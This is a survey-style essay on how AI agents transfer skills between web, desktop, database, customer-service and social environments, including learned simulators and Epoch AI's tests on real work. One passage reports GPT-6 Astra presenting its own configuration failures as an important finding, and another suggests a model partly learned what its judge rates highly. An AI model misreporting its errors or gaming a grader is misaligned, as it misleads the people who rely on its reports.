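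Scoring may explain part of that difference. Xi and colleagues used partial rewards in WebShop and BabyAI, while Liu and colleagues counted only complete successes. An agent that learns to buy roughly the right shirt improves its score in the first study but not in the second.

All four of Meta's environments list the valid actions in the prompt, but the Llama models' scores still fell, so dependence on a list can't be the general reason for poor transfer. The most useful next test would be to run the unmodified Qwen models through Meta's procedure, to show how much the starting point matters.

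### Keeping the interface and changing the subject

Transfer looks better when the agent keeps the same tools. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models a sandbox, an isolated Linux computer with a terminal, a file editor and a command for finishing. They trained the models by reinforcement learning on ordinary reading tasks about encyclopedia articles, fiction, news and similar texts. The texts were in files, sometimes mixed with unrelated files, so the models had to find and read them. The researchers tested the models on different subjects with the same tools.

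Qwen3-4B, a small general model, improved in every subject. Its maths score rose from 32.5% to 53.3% and its chemistry score from 49.3% to 63.3%. A 30-billion-parameter coding model improved much less. Its score on long documents rose from 23.9% to 36.1%, but it gained at most three points in maths, physics, chemistry and software engineering, and its scores fell slightly in biomedicine and instruction following.

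Before training, the small model used the computer badly. It did worse at maths with the sandbox than without it, and averaged 23.7 turns per task. After training, it averaged 7.0 turns and spent a larger share of them working with files and running calculations, so it had evidently learned to use the computer, which the coding model could already do. When Cheng and colleagues put the training texts in the prompt instead of in files, the small model reached only 37.7% in maths, so having to look for the texts seems to have been an important part of the training.

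### New apps and operating systems

Graphical interfaces fall between these cases. Most have buttons, menus and text boxes, but the conventions vary. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MMBench-GUI* that designs differ between desktops and phones, and even between applications on one platform. Accessibility trees also differ between platforms.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) repeats the kinds of task found in the phone benchmark AndroidWorld in apps that the benchmark doesn't use. Eleven agents completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in the original apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 29 points on task templates taken from AndroidWorld. The agents with the highest original scores lost the most, as one would expect if developers had tuned their agents to the familiar apps. However, agents with high scores also have more points to lose, and some of the new apps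 may be harder to use.

An agent's general strategy seems to transfer to a new operating system better than its commands do. *OS-Helix* (2026) describes agents that combine mouse actions with code. Training them only on Ubuntu also improved their performance on WindowsAgentArena, a set of Windows tasks. In the failed attempts, the 27-billion-parameter agent often chose the right strategy but wrote commands in the style of Bash, the usual Linux shell, although its instructions allowed only Python. AgentLM made a similar mistake when it wrote `click`, the name it had learned, in a shop that had renamed the action.

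Developers can also transfer the harness and leave the model unchanged. *GUI-HARVEST* (2026) selects a harness by its results on OSWorld, freezes it and adds only the adapters that Windows needs. With GPT-5, the harness completed 64.75% of the Windows tasks. This approach avoids the forgetting that comes with training.

Agents can be trained on several platforms at once, but *UI-MOPD* (2026) warns that simply combining desktop and phone data can blur the habits that suit each one. Xi and colleagues' mixture of five text environments worked well, but those environments are easy to tell apart, while a desktop window and a phone screen can look much more alike. Some tasks also span several platforms. *JarvisGUI* (2026) tests agents on tasks that pass results between Android, Windows and Ubuntu, and finds that open-source agents have trouble keeping track of what they have transferred.

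### Learning to predict an environment

An agent chooses an action. A world model, or learned simulator, does the other half of the work, predicting what the environment will return:

predicted observation = f(description of the environment, history, action)

Skill at predicting may transfer better than skill at acting. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict only the output of terminal commands. GPT-5.2 then compared the model's predictions with the real outputs.

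| What the model predicted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal output (trained) | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering tools | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Search results | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Other tools, called through MCP | 53.5 | 58.5 |

Scores in the three untrained domains rose by an average of 9.4 points, which was two thirds of the gain on terminal output. For Xi and colleagues' larger acting model, the equivalent share was about 8%.

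There is good reason to expect a difference. Many environments share rules, such as that a missing file causes an error and a deleted record stays deleted. A predictor can use these rules anywhere, while an agent also needs to know which action the new environment requires. But the two percentages come from different models and scales, so they can only be compared roughly. The gains in prediction also appeared within the first ten training steps, fast enough to suggest that the model was partly learning what kind of answer the judge rates highly.

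*WebWorld* gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on over a million recorded web sessions, then fine-tuned it on small samples from other domains. With 1,500 examples of graphical interfaces, it scored 0.705 out of 1, compared with 0.322 for an ordinary Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the same examples. For API services the scores were 0.299 and 0.088, but 3,000 examples nearly closed the gap, with scores of 0.292 and 0.258.

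### From predicting to acting

Training a model to predict also made it a better agent. After the Qwen Team trained its model only on single predictions, with no tool calls, the model's score rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. On Claw-Eval, which covers everyday digital work not included in the prediction training, its score rose from 53.6 to 64.9.

One task, setting up a mailing list, shows how this could work. The mail server kept rejecting messages to the list's address. Before the training, the model predicted that changing the delivery route would be enough, and it tried one routing setting after another until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject an unknown recipient before looking at the route, so it added the address to the list of known recipients. Across Terminal-Bench attempts, the accuracy of such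 predictions rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. However, this compares the model only with itself before the extra training. An equal amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task might also have improved the model.

A simulator can also be used to train a separate agent. Xiao and colleagues had agents attempt tasks inside WebWorld, kept 8,000 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model's success rate on WebArena's websites rose from 9.8% to 20.7%. The Qwen Team trained an agent by reinforcement learning on simulated tools and tested it on real services in a benchmark called MCPMark. The agent's success rate rose from 28.6% to 47.6% with Postgres, a database system, and from 33.3% to 38.1% with WebArena. These percentages fit 21 tasks per service, which would mean the agent completed only about four more database tasks and one more web task.

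When the simulator's instructions lacked details of the hidden state and directions on how to respond, simulated training lowered the WebArena score to 28.6%. The instructions can also shape the agent's habits. The Qwen Team had a simulated search engine leave full answers out of its result summaries, so the agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. An agent trained on a live search engine learned to open fewer, because real summaries often contained enough information. On *WideSearch*, a test of gathering information from the real web, the agent trained in the simulator scored 50.3% and the agent trained on the live search engine scored 45.6%.

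A simulator used alone fails the first condition for a grounded environment, because no database or file system exists apart from the text it generates. Xiao and colleagues also found that WebWorld too often shows an agent's action producing the intended result. An agent trained in WebWorld may learn that its clicks always work, so testing it in the real environment is essential.

### Pairs of environments that need testing

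The two detailed studies of transfer between environments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly in text games, simulated rooms and a simplified shop. The prediction experiments used larger models but trained them differently. Larger agents may well transfer more, but they may also gain less because, like Cheng and colleagues' coding model, they already have the general habits that the small models learned from training.

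None of these experiments trained an agent on desktop tasks and tested it on unclear database requests, or trained it to negotiate and tested it in customer service. WebShop's results are a poor guide to such cases because its agent only searches and clicks, and doesn't converse with anyone.

To find out why transfer fails, researchers could train an agent to change orders through a shop's website, then test it on the same orders through SQL and on a different company's records through a similar website. Failure only with SQL would mean the interface was the obstacle, while failure only at the other company would mean the agent had learned the details of one shop.

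## How the environments compare

The table compares the five main kinds of environment, using WebArena for the web, OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 for the desktop, BIRD-Interact for databases, τ-bench and its successors for customer service, and SOTOPIA for social settings.

| | Web | Desktop | Database | Customer service | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Page text or screenshots | Screenshots, files, command output | Table structure, query results, the user's answers | The customer's messages, tool results | The partner's words and gestures |
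| What an action refers to | A page element or address | A screen position, file or program | Tables, columns, rows and values | The customer's records, sometimes their phone | The partner's wishes and what both have said |
| When errors show | Usually on the next page, but an edit to the wrong record may look fine | A bad click in the next screenshot, a wrong detail perhaps never | Bad syntax at once, a wrong meaning perhaps never | A rejected tool call at once, a broken rule perhaps never | In the next reply, or long afterwards |
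| Whether the agent can undo them | Often, unless an order has shipped | Often, but not a sent email | Before committing the change, or later from a backup | Often not | It can apologise but not unsay anything |
| Who else changes the state | Nobody on a copied site, many people on a live one | Usually nobody, but a manager or a moving page in some OSWorld 2.0 tasks | Nobody, though the user may add a request | The customer, in the telecom tasks | The partner, on every turn |
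| What decides success | The site's contents or the agent's answer | The final files and records | Query results or executable tests | The final database and some required facts | A language model's opinion |

Web and desktop work are the most alike. Customer service consists of conversation, as SOTOPIA does, but success depends on an exact check of the records, as in database management. An agent trained to talk well may therefore be less prepared for customer service than it appears.

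### Noticing and undoing mistakes

How soon errors become visible probably matters most for transfer. A desktop agent that opens the wrong menu sees it in the next screenshot, so it can do much of its task by acting, checking the screen, and continuing if the screen seems right. That habit is much less useful with a database. The query that returned Ben as the shop's best customer produced a tidy result, and the agent would have had to look up Ben's orders to find the refund. In a conversation, there may be nothing to look up yet. When Alex promised Sam a salad for the next day, no check that evening could have shown whether Alex would keep the promise.

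The retry formula from the discussion of clicking suggests how much this could matter. Suppose an agent gets 95% of its steps right in two environments and can retry any mistake it notices. If it notices four in five mistakes in the first environment but one in five in the second, it completes 81% of 20-step tasks in the first and 44% in the second. These rates of noticing are invented, but the example shows that an agent's score can fall sharply in a new environment even if it chooses actions as well as before.

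An agent that has practised where mistakes are easy to undo may have learned to press buttons just to see what they do. In τ-bench's shop, this can ruin the task, because an order can be exchanged only once. Similarly, an agent trained on copied websites can rely on what it read 20 steps ago, because nobody else edits the site. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase order task, however, the manager changes the spending limit while the agent is working, so the limit it read earlier may be out of date.

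Different kinds of scoring can reward opposite habits. SOTOPIA's judge gives partial credit for compromising. In τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that offers a customer half of a refund the policy forbids has broken the policy and scores zero. Nobody has trained an agent in SOTOPIA and tested it on those tasks, so this conflict is a prediction, but testing it would take few resources.

### Borderline environments

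Four kinds of test are hard to classify under the three conditions for a grounded environment.

| Test | Actions change a separate state | Observations depend on it | Verdict comes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traces (Mind2Web) | No | No | No |
| Text games (ALFWorld) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned simulators (WebWorld) | No | Loosely, if the instructions describe a state | Not without an outside check |
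| Conversations scored by a model (SOTOPIA) | Arguably | Yes | No |

Recorded traces fail all three conditions, but they test whether an agent can find the right search box on a real page. Anyone who uses "grounding" to mean locating an element, as the developers of clicking benchmarks do, could reasonably count them. The difference between a recording and a working site is partly a matter of degree. If a tester saved every page an agent could reach and moved the agent between them according to its clicks, the recording would work as a site for read-only tasks. It would stop working once the agent wrote something, because nobody can save a page for every possible message.

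ALFWorld grounds an agent's actions within the game, because the program tracks where objects such as soap are, and an agent that looks in the wrong cabinet won't find them. Bisk and colleagues, who argue that some meaning can't come from text alone, might still say that an agent in a text game has learned nothing about soap. Success in ALFWorld is weak evidence that an agent could act in a real kitchen.

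Learned simulators are harder to judge. Luo and colleagues allow an environment's transitions to be learned or defined implicitly by a language model, and its states to be hidden variables or past dialogue, so WebWorld clearly qualifies as an environment. Whether it is grounded depends on whose text the first condition refers to. The agent writes none of the simulator's text, so the simulated files are external to the agent, and it can be wrong about them. But nothing forces the simulator to stay consistent with its earlier output. A tester could have the agent delete a file, do ten unrelated things and then list the folder. On a real computer the file would be gone, but a simulator might list it again.

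It is sensible to draw the line at whether an ordinary program keeps the record. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, a language model writes the customer's messages, but a program stores the phone's settings and a check inspects them. A website simulator built the same way could meet all three conditions. This standard may be too strict for training alone, since practice in WebWorld roughly doubled a small model's success on WebArena. That result is a good reason to use simulators, though the improvement was measured on working websites.

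Luo and colleagues' definition is also broad enough to include SOTOPIA, because it allows past dialogue as a state and a preference model as a source of reward. A defender could add that for some goals, such as persuading someone, that person's opinion determines whether the agent succeeded. SOTOPIA's verdict, however, comes from a third party that only reads the transcript and may be wrong about the partner. A conversation in which a real buyer decides whether to pay would meet the third condition, even if the words were the same.

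### Four kinds of transfer

Luo and colleagues distinguish between giving an agent new tasks in the same environment and changing the environment while keeping the task the same, as when a robot must grasp a cup with different friction. For software agents, changes to the environment need dividing further, because an online shop can rename its buttons, offer a different interface, or be replaced by another shop. In the notation for environments, S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and T is the transition function.

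- New tasks keep S, A and T, and change the instruction, the reward or the starting state.
- A renamed interface gives each action *a* exactly one new name, f(a), with the same effect: T′(s, f(a)) = T(s, a).
- A different interface to the same system keeps S, but the actions no longer match one to one. One SQL statement may replace a dozen clicks, or do something the website doesn't allow.
- A different system changes S and T, and usually A as well.

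Agents have handled new tasks best. Xi and colleagues' larger model improved by 60 points on the harder half of WebShop after training on the easier half. Cheng and colleagues' small model also improved in every subject when it kept the same computer tools.

The PIPE experiments test agents on a renamed interface, and the results vary widely. On WebShop, AgentLM lost nearly all of its gain from training, while Qwen3-8B kept almost all of its own.

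There is much less evidence about moving an agent to a different interface to the same system. Song and colleagues compared browsing with API calls on the same websites, and Hsu and Lu compared direct tools with intermediaries. Both found large differences in performance, but neither trained an agent on one interface and tested it on the other. In the closest experiment, Shridhar and colleagues' 2020 work on ALFWorld, an agent trained in text did far worse in the visual house. Giving it perfect vision and movement recovered most of the loss, so much of what it had learned about the tasks carried over. It is unknown whether this holds for a current model moving from a website to SQL.

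Xi and colleagues found small average gains, while Liu and colleagues, who tested different systems, found small losses. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* found that phone agents' average success rate fell by about 11 points in unfamiliar apps. These studies used different models and scales, so we can't rank the four changes by comparing the drops.

A benchmark can also introduce one of these changes by accident. APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal work, gives agents 79 tools, many of which are only wrappers around well-known Python packages for editing documents. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) suspect that models would do better with the packages themselves than with the wrappers' unfamiliar syntax. If so, part of the score measures how well a model handles a changed interface rather than how well it does legal work.

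The Remote Labor Index is a set of real freelance projects that includes video editing and 3D design. One of its harnesses runs on Ubuntu, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so agents have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. Agents may do worse as a result, and a freelancer who had to switch programs for every client probably would too.

### High scores from one general model

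A single general model can now do well on several of these benchmarks. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.5 led τ-Knowledge's bank tasks and was among the top few models on OSWorld 2.0, although it completed well under half the tasks on either. GPT-6 Astra has high scores on both OSWorld 2.0 and ScreenSpot-Pro, but this is weaker evidence of breadth because finding things on a screen is part of desktop work.

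One explanation is that the model has learned something general, such as checking the result of each action before taking the next. Another is that its developer trained it separately on customer service, desktops and databases. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms and updating customer records, so it had good reason to train on such work. Both explanations predict high scores in familiar kinds of environment.

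Agents can do well by training on each kind of environment separately. The largest model in *AgentRL* scored well above GPT-5 on five of AgentBench's environments after training in all five. Readers can tell that this result isn't transfer because the paper lists the training environments, which commercial developers generally don't do. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) complains that these developers often publish scores for coding agents with very little information about the harness, prompts or tools. He notes that, by the published figures alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would seem to be better at agentic coding than GPT-6.

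A developer could settle the question by training a model without one kind of environment, such as databases, and comparing it with a model that had practised on them. Outsiders can't run that experiment, but they can test models on software too new to have featured much in training. Epoch AI's SpireClimb includes such a test (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game almost a decade old, by clicking on the screen. GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest. Since it might have learned the old game's strategies from the internet, the researchers also tested it on the sequel, released in 2026, where it won 35% of games at the hardest difficulty.

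The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the model's higher win rate there doesn't mean it plays the new game better. Top human players win an estimated 85% of games at the original's hardest setting and about 95% at the sequel's. The model's win rate was about a fifth of theirs in the old game and over a third in the new one, which is hard to explain if it had only memorised advice about the old game. The result supports transfer to a similar system but has little bearing on a move from games to, for example, accounts.

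For a customer whose software resembles the training environments, it may not matter which explanation is right, but it matters more for a company with internal software that no AI developer has seen.

### Epoch AI's own work tasks

In November 2026, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included the two top-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 had set the index's record of 174 that month, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

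The idea came from Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, which proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and periodically checking how well AI does them. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, began with tasks from his own job, and the agents failed all of them.

Mantell and Stewart describe an October round that tested six slightly older models on 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

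Epoch graded the models' work against the criteria it would use for an employee, with 100% meaning that it could hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The criteria they met may have been the easy ones, so this score doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

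The best models did well at coding and data analysis and worse at work that needed judgement. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow when designing a graphic, but it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Unlike the query that named Ben, this mistake left an obvious sign in the results, but GPT-6 Astra reported the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

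Epoch's tasks are closer to ordinary work than those in most benchmarks. Brand and Burnham point out that tests of paid work usually give one fixed request, with no chance to ask questions or get feedback, and often supply only the relevant files. The October round gave agents more realistic surroundings but still allowed only one attempt. This put them at a disadvantage compared with a new employee, who could ask a colleague whether a chart looked too busy.

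The sample is also small and comes from one workplace. Epoch had already dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the test useful but tends to hold down the average score, so comparing rounds may understate progress.

The models may have failed because they lacked practice with Epoch's kind of work or because the tasks were harder than those in standard benchmarks, so the failures don't show that skills didn't transfer. Giving the same models equally difficult tasks from a more familiar kind of office would help distinguish between these explanations.
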